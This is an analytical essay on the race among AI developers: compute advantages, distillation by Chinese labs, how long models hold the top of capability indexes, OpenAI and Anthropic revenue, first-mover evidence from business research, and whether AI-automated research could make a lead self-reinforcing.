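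Electricity and data are weaker candidates. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but Qian points out that electricity does not replace the missing chips. Developers in both countries start training on much the same internet text, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Later stages need specialised data, and Qian considers the Chinese industry that produces it much less developed than the American one.

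Distillation has probably become more valuable since R1 because American developers now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and distillation lets a follower skip some of that compute. MiniMax's queries to Claude focused on coding agents, and ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding by agents, which is consistent with distillation having helped. But coding is also easy to check automatically, so Chinese developers could have made fast progress there by themselves.

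Making distillation harder may provide the best test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect organised copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. The change can't happen quickly, because the lag would grow by only one month per month even if Chinese progress stopped completely.

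Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could widen to nine months. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, so a wider gap in 2027 would not show which of the two measures caused it. Comparing Chinese developers with one another might help. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories depend more on distillation than those inside large technology companies, which have data from their own products. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, Moonshot and Z.ai should lose more ground than ByteDance.

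### How long a follower needs if the leader stops

If the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind may need much longer than six months to catch up, because it has been copying the leader and gradually runs out of things to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on prizes, calculates how much longer it takes.

In this model, a follower's speed has two parts:

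follower's speed = own research + δ × gap in capability

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and copying slows with it, until near the end the follower is relying almost entirely on its own research. Let u be the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research speed is constant, then

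catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

For a follower that is six months behind, this gives:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

Gan's main scenario, which also lets compute grow and AI speed up research, assumes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, which implies that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. Both times are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the 81% is not evidence about China. With the same catch-up time but a lag of eight months, the simpler formula gives a share of 58%.

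Gan's 12 months and IFP's 13 measure different things. IFP's figure is how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could not distil and US developers kept going. Gan's is how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped and the follower could keep copying. If a follower is 6.5 months behind and gets half of its progress from copying, the formula gives a catch-up time of nine months. If the leader also cut off all copying on the day it stopped, the follower would progress at half its former speed and need 13 months.

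A follower's lag behind the trend can also differ from the time it needs to match a particular model. Kimi K3 was five or six months behind the US trend, but on scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos only in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Mythos was well above earlier US models, and Chinese scores were rising more slowly than American ones. 80,000 Hours, writing almost two years after the release of R1, also expected a Chinese equivalent "within months".

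A leader that slows down without stopping may never lose its lead. In Gan's model, the follower cannot overtake as long as the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main scenario, that speed is about 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader could cut the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to about 0.9% and stay ahead. If the leader cuts that share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

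The follower is slow to catch up because it has less compute. If it had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Growth in compute also shortens the time needed. If both sides pause for a year while their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that then restarts alone needs 8.6 months to catch up, or 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

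### What a small advantage is worth

The table below uses the IFP rule to calculate the lead at smaller ratios. The last column assumes that copying always halves the lead, as IFP estimates it does for China.

| Compute ratio | Lead without copying | Lead if copying halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 months | 1.0 month |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 5.4 months |
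| 16 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so the rule gives it a lead of one to two months. The lower compute ratios for the two countries give similar results. The Freedom Frequency gives a ratio of seven and a US lead of six to nine months, which implies that a 1.5-fold advantage gives a lead of 1.3 to 1.9 months. The Federal Reserve's shares and a seven-month lag imply a lead of 1.7 months. In the scenario based on Gan's model of prizes, the same advantage gave a lead of 2.3 months.

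These figures assume that the relation holds for ratios far below the ones it comes from, and copying may work differently at these lower ratios. If distillation is worth a four-fold increase in compute to any developer that uses it, it could cancel a 1.5-fold disadvantage, and the follower would trail only by the time it takes to collect the data and train on it. But a developer that is nearly level with its rival has less to learn from the rival's model than one that is a year behind.

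OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If compute rises in proportion to spending, a developer that wanted 1.5 times as much compute would have to spend another $25 billion a year, and keep up the extra spending as its rivals grew, to stay about two months ahead.

Far less expensive choices can add as much lead as more compute. Cutting safety testing from three months to one gains two months. A better method can gain even more: the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 was equivalent to more than five months of progress at the recent pace. By the IFP rule, a developer would need over three times as much compute to gain that much from chips alone.

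## Does arriving first pay, and for how long?

Since early 2024, a leading model has typically lost first place after about seven weeks. Launching a product early can help a company more than having the best model first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and still had the most popular chatbot four years later, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026.

### How long a model stays on top

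According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 led for the next-longest time, 98 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

A model's time in first place can get shorter because rivals are closer or because developers release models more often. Suppose a developer is always four months ahead of its rivals and releases a better model every two months. Each model leads for only two months before the developer's own next model replaces it, and no rival ever takes first place. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations of the record: GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, and competition has since become fiercer, with smaller, more frequent improvements.

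Many of the changes took place inside OpenAI. Of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and August 2026, seven replaced another OpenAI model. GPT-5, for example, lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored only half a point more. Grouping the records by company gives much longer stays:

| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
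| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |

OpenAI was in first place for 93% of this period, which ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

But rivals have also come closer. Epoch AI's scores show how long other companies took to match some of OpenAI's leading models:

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to match it | Days taken |
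|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

Rivals needed almost a year to match GPT-4 but only about seven to 15 weeks to match the later models. The later models led for less time mostly because rivals caught up faster, but also because OpenAI often replaced its own models.

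Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In one version of Epoch AI's June data, Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, but revised scores in September put Fable 5 ahead. Epoch AI counts a change of leader however small the increase in score, and says that counting only statistically significant increases would moderately lengthen several stays in the lead.

On the revised scores, Fable 5 still led at the end of August. It had been in first place for 83 days, already one of the five longest runs since GPT-4's release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later passed it. Anthropic retook the lead in November, and OpenAI then matched Anthropic's score. First place has moved between companies more often since June than in the previous two years.

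### What OpenAI kept and what it lost

No chatbot has matched ChatGPT's popularity, according to Minval Politika's Russian summary of a November 2026 article in *The Economist*. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's, but its share of the two companies' combined sales was already falling. The table gives their run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. The figures for the end of 2024 come from *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025), and the later ones from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

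| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 85% |
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 70% |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | 38% |

OpenAI lost share even though its run rate tripled in the year to August 2026. Run rates are also easy to get wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion, whereas earlier reports had implied about $70 billion.

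Quarterly revenue gives a firmer date for the change, with Anthropic passing OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of the year, and Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over the same nine months. Anthropic's reported growth rates imply quarterly revenue of about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion.

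Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the part that intermediaries keep. This difference makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is, but Anthropic would probably still be ahead without it. Its third-quarter revenue would fall to OpenAI's level only if intermediaries kept 41% of all Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI with a different product rather than a more popular chatbot. *The Economist* describes two phases of competition. OpenAI won the first, when chatbots were the main product, and Anthropic won the second, when most of the money came from agents that write software. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025, and its use grew rapidly in 2026. Dan Niles, an investor quoted by Asianet Newsable, adds that Anthropic focused on businesses, which are willing to pay, while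 OpenAI focused on consumers, who are used to getting internet services free.

ChatGPT's hold on consumers also shows some signs of weakening. In India, the largest market for both companies, downloads of the Claude app rose more than 15-fold in a year while downloads of ChatGPT fell by 21%. However, downloads measure new users, so an app that most interested people already have will get fewer downloads even if nobody leaves. Claude also started from a much smaller base.

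### Does the best model earn the most?

In mid-2026, the company leading the ECI had slower revenue growth than its rival. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for most of the second quarter, but its revenue grew 18% while Anthropic's more than doubled and passed it. Anthropic led the index for most of the summer, but its revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's rose to nearly 50%.

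One reason is that customers choose models for particular uses, not for their average score across many benchmarks. A company choosing a coding agent cares about how well it codes, what it costs and whether it is reliable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi blames Anthropic's slower quarter partly on the practical quality of its models compared with its rivals'. Although Fable 5 ranked first on the index, customers had concerns about how Fable retained their data, and many disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

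Price mattered as well. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and agents that automate customers' work. Because all of these changed within a few months, two quarters of revenue can't show how much a better model is worth by itself.

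More revenue does not necessarily mean more profit. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. The companies may define these losses differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain most of it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that the number of tokens a company serves is a better sign of long-term leadership than quarterly revenue. He says OpenAI's share of tokens is growing because it charges less for them. Whether those low prices are profitable in the end depends on customers staying when prices rise or costs fall.

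New models matter a great deal to sales. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of that revenue came from customers moving from one Claude model to the next, who might not all have left for a competitor otherwise. Still, a model earns most of its money soon after release, and a developer that stopped releasing models would lose most of its income within months.

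By the IFP rule, OpenAI would need to spend about $25 billion more a year on compute to stay two months ahead of an otherwise equal rival. That is half of its annualized revenue in October. For the lead alone to justify the expense, it would have to raise revenue by at least 50%, even if serving the extra customers cost nothing. But the additional chips could also serve customers, so the lead would not have to justify the whole expense.

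### What happened to pioneers in other markets

Business researchers have studied the effects of entering a market early for decades, and for a long time most found that it gave businesses an advantage. Many of their studies used PIMS, a database in which one person at each business reported whether it had been "one of the pioneers" in its market. Pioneers had an average market share of about 30%. But the database left out businesses that had failed, and 52% of the businesses it included called themselves pioneers, including some that competed directly with each other.

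Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided these problems by using sources from when each market was forming. They searched hundreds of articles and books to find the first company to sell each of 36 kinds of product, from cameras to video games, and looked up how it was doing in 1990. They also identified each market's early leader, the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

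| | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. MITS, for example, was selling personal computers before Apple, though many people think of Apple as the pioneer. In markets that began after the Second World War, early leaders entered an average of five years after the pioneer, and the typical pioneer led for only five years.

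Older studies put pioneers' average market share at about 30%, while Golder and Tellis found 10%. About half of this gap arises because the older studies left out pioneers that failed, since those that survived had an average share of 19%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to older studies mistaking successful later entrants for pioneers.

Golder and Tellis's comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers, because a company counts as an early leader only if it is already winning. Their results also depend on how they define each market. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) points out that they treat 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a later entrant. 3M's machine needed coated paper, so one could equally call Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers.

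Whether OpenAI was a pioneer with ChatGPT also depends on how one defines the market. Companies had offered chatbots for years before ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI was an early leader in the broad chatbot market. It was closer to a pioneer in the narrower market for chatbots that can help with almost any written task. Coding agents may be a separate market again. If so, OpenAI failed to carry its early position into the next market, rather than losing it to Anthropic.

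However, Lieberman and Montgomery describe an analysis of 90 tests from 22 studies in which VanderWerf and Mahon found no significant bias from leaving out failed companies. But a study that used all four of the methods VanderWerf and Mahon questioned had a 99% chance of finding an advantage for pioneers, compared with 8% for a study that used none of them. Measuring success by market share had the strongest effect.

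Being first looks worse when researchers measure profit. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports a 2003 finding by Boulding and Christen that pioneers were on average less profitable in the long run. Lieberman now says first movers do not do well on balance, though being first is better in some circumstances.

Pioneers tend to lose their advantage when technology changes quickly. European companies that pioneered second-generation mobile networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often in markets where later entrants could use better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality, and better where customers cared more about variety. AI models improve quickly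 and many customers pay for quality, so this evidence suggests that AI pioneers will find it hard to stay ahead.

### Which advantages can AI developers keep?

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) identifies three main ways a pioneer can benefit: staying ahead in technology, taking scarce resources first, and winning customers who would find it expensive or difficult to switch. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) adds network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. He argues that a pioneer's advantage will not last unless at least one of these is present.

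A technical lead in AI rarely lasts, because rivals can copy methods and learn from released models. To stay ahead, a developer must keep producing better models, so its production rate matters more than having arrived first. That could change if using AI to do AI research made one developer's lead self-reinforcing.

Chips are the scarcest resource, and developers can reserve them years ahead. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 times its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. OpenAI can't use capacity that Anthropic has reserved, but this advantage goes to whoever can pay for it. OpenAI built early and had more compute, yet Anthropic found enough chips to overtake it in sales. The commitment is also a risk, because Anthropic has to pay even if demand falls. Lieberman observes that taking resources first seldom gives a large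 advantage in practice.

Switching costs appear low for many of the customers who spend the most. On Vercel, a platform through which software developers can use models from many companies, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, perhaps because developers sent large amounts of routine work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude on harder tasks. Vercel's customers probably switch more readily than most because the platform makes it easy, and the figures do not show how many use several models at once.

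*The Economist* reports a similar shift among the heaviest users of AI agents, who are nearly always software engineers. A small number of them account for a disproportionate share of sales, and many have begun moving to cheaper models. Use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has also grown sharply in recent months. A company that has built its own tools around one model, trained its staff to use it or signed a long contract would find it harder to leave. Switching may become more difficult as agents take on more of a company's work, but the difficulty has not yet stopped large customers from moving.

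Network effects are weak for chatbots. A messaging app is useless if nobody else has it, whereas ChatGPT is about as useful to one person whether or not their friends use it. The effect would be stronger if other companies built tools that worked only with one developer's model. Platforms like Vercel counteract this by making it easier to switch models.

Habit and reputation better explain ChatGPT's lasting popularity. Lieberman and Montgomery review studies in which shoppers learned more about pioneering brands than about later ones, remembered them more easily and were more likely to choose them. Someone satisfied with ChatGPT has little reason to test every new model, even if trying one is free. This loyalty would be worth more to OpenAI if more of those people paid.

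A pioneer also gives its rivals useful information. ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot, and later entrants did not have to pay to find out. Montgomery and Lieberman count this benefit to rivals among the disadvantages of going first, along with sudden changes in technology and the difficulty established companies have adapting to them.

Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that a pioneer's advantage fades over time but is larger if the pioneer has the market to itself for longer. They also find that price and advertising affect sales more than order of entry does. For most of ChatGPT's first year and a half, no rival had a model better than GPT-4. Today, a developer that launches a new kind of product and relies on having the best model to sell it may have only two or three months before a rival can match it.

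## Will AI that does AI research make a lead grow?

AI that does AI research will make a lead grow if it speeds up the leader more than copying helps the follower. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the leading developers may be near that point but do not show that any has passed it. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported smaller effects or none. In November the top two developers were still level in public test scores.

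### Why past turnover might not continue

Leads have lasted only weeks or months since early 2024, but people did most of the research in that period. A rival could hire those people, read their papers or have the same idea independently. If models do the research instead, a developer's research rate depends on how good its best model is and how many copies its chips can run. The developer with the best model then makes discoveries faster, which gives it a better model and speeds up its research again. This process, in which AI helps to build its own successors, is called recursive self-improvement.

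The leader can also keep its best research model private, which prevents rivals from distilling it. This is already happening to some extent. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent gains include three that finished training between July and October 2026 but were still unreleased in early November.

### When feedback outruns copying

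A simple pair of equations shows when such a lead grows. Write L for the leader's capability and F for the follower's:

leader's progress per year = a + f × L

follower's progress per year = b + f × F + d × (L − F)

Here a and b stand for everything that does not depend on capability, such as human researchers. The feedback rate f is how much each extra point of capability adds to yearly progress, after allowing for discoveries getting harder. The copying rate d is how much of the gap the follower closes each year by copying, as in Gan's model of a leader that stops. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

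change in the gap per year = (a − b) + (f − d) × gap

If a and b are equal, the gap widens when f is greater than d and narrows when it is smaller.

For illustration, suppose the leader is 6 points ahead on the ECI and gains 14 points a year. With f at 0.7, its speed doubles about once a year. The follower's prospects then depend on how fast it copies:

| Copying rate (d) | Gap now | Gap after two years | Lead now | Lead after two years |
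|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 points | 3.3 points | 6.1 months | 0.7 months |
| 0.4 | 6 points | 10.9 points | 6.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 0 | 6 points | 24.3 points | 6.1 months | 6.1 months |

The capability gap converges in the first row and diverges in the other two, but the lead in months never grows. Without copying, the follower makes the same discoveries as the leader six months later, and those six months contain more and more progress. With some copying, the capability gap can nearly double while the lead in months falls by more than half. This kind of feedback doesn't help a developer that wants time alone in a market, but it may greatly help one that wants the largest possible advantage in capability.

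For the lead in months to grow, the leader needs something else that the follower lacks, such as faster growth in compute. Faster revenue growth could fund this. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. However, Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 to an annual rate of only a little over fourfold.

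Feedback can also enlarge a gap without making it grow forever. Suppose extra compute adds 3 points a year to the leader's progress and the copying rate is 1.0. The gap settles at 3 points without feedback and at 6 points when f is 0.5.

Faster progress across the industry does not imply a growing gap either. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. Suppose two developers would each score 0.8 alone, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's advances. Together they score 1.1, so their combined progress accelerates. The score for the gap between them is only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the gap shrinks. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, where laboratories share little and one has stronger internal feedback than the others, their capabilities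 gradually diverge.

### RAND's simulations of two economies

The most detailed model of a self-reinforcing lead is about countries or groups of countries, not AI developers. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) compares a leading and a following economy after the arrival of AGI, which in this model can replace human workers in any job. Sytsma asks when a temporary head start becomes a decisive economic advantage, meaning a gap that keeps widening and that the follower cannot close on its own.

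The model tracks gaps in technology (x), in how widely each economy deploys AI (z), and in hardware (h). All are logarithms of the ratio between the two economies. After the initial head start has faded, they change each year by

technology: λx·x + β·min(z, h)

deployment: ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

hardware: μ·y + λh·h

where y is the income gap. Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. A negative value means the gap tends to close, as when knowledge spreads, and a positive λx means that better technology helps the leader improve its technology further. The other terms link the gaps: economies learn from using AI (β), deploy better AI more widely (ρ) and spend income on hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware holds deployment back (τ).

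Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether investment responds to higher productivity quickly or slowly. With plentiful hardware and fast investment, the gap can widen in two ways. Technology may reinforce itself strongly enough to outweigh the forces that close the deployment gap, or deployment and learning may drive each other. If every λ is negative, this second route requires

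β × ρ > λx × λz

If technology and deployment gaps each tend to close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04, so the gap widens even if β and ρ are each only a little above 0.2. Slow investment delays the effect on income but doesn't change whether the gap widens.

Scarce hardware slows the leader's deployment, but the leader can use its higher income to buy more. With fast investment, this loop widens the gap if

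β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma equates to spending 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, β again has to exceed 0.2. If μ is 0.003, close to current spending, β would have to exceed 13, far above any value Sytsma considers. When hardware is scarce and investment is slow, the same loop operates with longer delays, and capital built up from past income adds to it.

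Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Deployment gap's effect on itself (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Hardware gap's effect on itself (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Learning from deployment (β) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of technology on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 |
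| Effect of income on hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Effect of hardware shortage (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Length of initial head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

The economies converged in 21% of the simulations. In 28%, the gap was widening but still modest after 20 years, with the leader's income about 30% higher on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start hardly affected how often the economies converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment was fast, the share of simulations with extreme gaps rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one.

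Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the extreme cases. The hardware loop produced another 80 cases, and deployment and learning alone produced two. These results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. A draw from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive about 62% of the time, so roughly 2,500 simulations included self-reinforcing technology by assumption. About 78% of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thought self-reinforcement had a 20% chance of being real would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%, rather than 51%.

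The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess. Sytsma starts from software progress that doubles effective compute every six months and assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals copy what they can. If only an eighth remained, the limit would be about 0.26.

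Sytsma then lets the follower respond once the leader's income is five times its own. In a policy he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, its supply chains and its ability to expand. In ecosystem containment, it limits where the leader can sell and deploy AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap:

| Follower's policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
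|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps, and strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps caused by self-reinforcing technology if the follower starts soon enough. But these figures partly reflect how Sytsma defines the policies, since even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, too little to make most of the positive values negative. The results without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 simulations.

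The feedback loops apply to AI developers better than the numbers do. A developer also learns from its customers and spends revenue on chips, and a head start matters more if those loops are strong. But a trailing developer can rent chips, raise money from investors and hire its rival's staff far more easily than a trailing country can rebuild its economy. Customers can also switch developers within days. These differences should make a developer's lead easier to close than a lead of the same size between countries.

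### How much faster has research become?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate appeared in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Automating work increases output more than it speeds up progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Much of the extra code may be longer than necessary or written for experiments that produce nothing useful.

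METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure progress directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty.

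Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it need not conflict with a doubling of overall progress. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes twice as fast:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index covers easy-to-check tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. The post also notes that one forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

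OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate is 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points, which covers a longer period. The main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people.

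A survey at OpenAI suggests a similar speedup. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, losing 30% of compute would cut speed by about 16%. Agents worth that much compute would therefore make research about 1.2 times as fast.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have been describing newer work, or using the term loosely for any help from AI.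 The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

Tests outside the companies show why the estimates differ. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But OpenAI's agents still fail on more than half of the company's own two- to four-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that real research is messier than benchmarks, and that the gap between them is growing.

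AI models are particularly weak at judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Research also requires choosing which questions to pursue, so AI may speed it up less than progress in these areas suggests.

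In the gap equation, f is roughly 0.6 if Anthropic's speed doubled in a year and AI caused 80% of the rise. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times would put f between about 0.2 and 1.0. A Chinese developer that is 6.5 months behind and gets half of its progress from copying has a copying rate of about 0.9. The central estimate of f is below that rate, so the lead over such a follower would not reinforce itself, but at the top of the range it would. The copying rate would fall if leaders kept more of their best models private.

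If Anthropic's research is accelerating much more than its rivals', it should start to pull away from them. Public test scores showed no sign of this by November. Unreleased models could hide a gap, but OpenAI has unreleased models too.

### What could stop a lead from feeding itself

AI that does research still needs chips for experiments. In the example above, even infinitely fast AI would make research only 2.2 times as fast if it could not speed up the other 45% of the work. Time can also be a limit. In Burtsev's model, an improvement helps with later research only after the developer has trained and tested a successor. If feedback is twice as strong as the rate at which research gets harder, and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however many experiments the developer runs.

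METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A shortage of chips would not necessarily help the follower, because if compute limits research, the developer with the most compute has the advantage. A leader with plenty of chips could therefore stay ahead, but a leader like Anthropic in mid-2026, with the best model but less compute than OpenAI, would gain less from its model.

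Discoveries may also get harder to make, which affects the leader first, while the follower still has easier ones ahead of it. If research gets harder faster than AI improves at it, f is negative and the gap closes even without copying. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, feedback starts too weak to sustain itself, becomes strong enough for a while, then weakens again about 30% of the way to the limit of current methods. A new method can move that limit and start another period of rapid growth. METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but that was after only a year of faster progress.

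Copying is harder to rule out, because a follower can steal a model it can't distil. A stolen model would close the gap at once and give the thief the same automated researcher, but not the leader's chips. If extra compute adds 3 points a year to the leader's progress and f exceeds d by 0.3, the leader would be about 8 points ahead again within two years of the theft. A follower would have to keep stealing models or learning the leader's methods to stay level.

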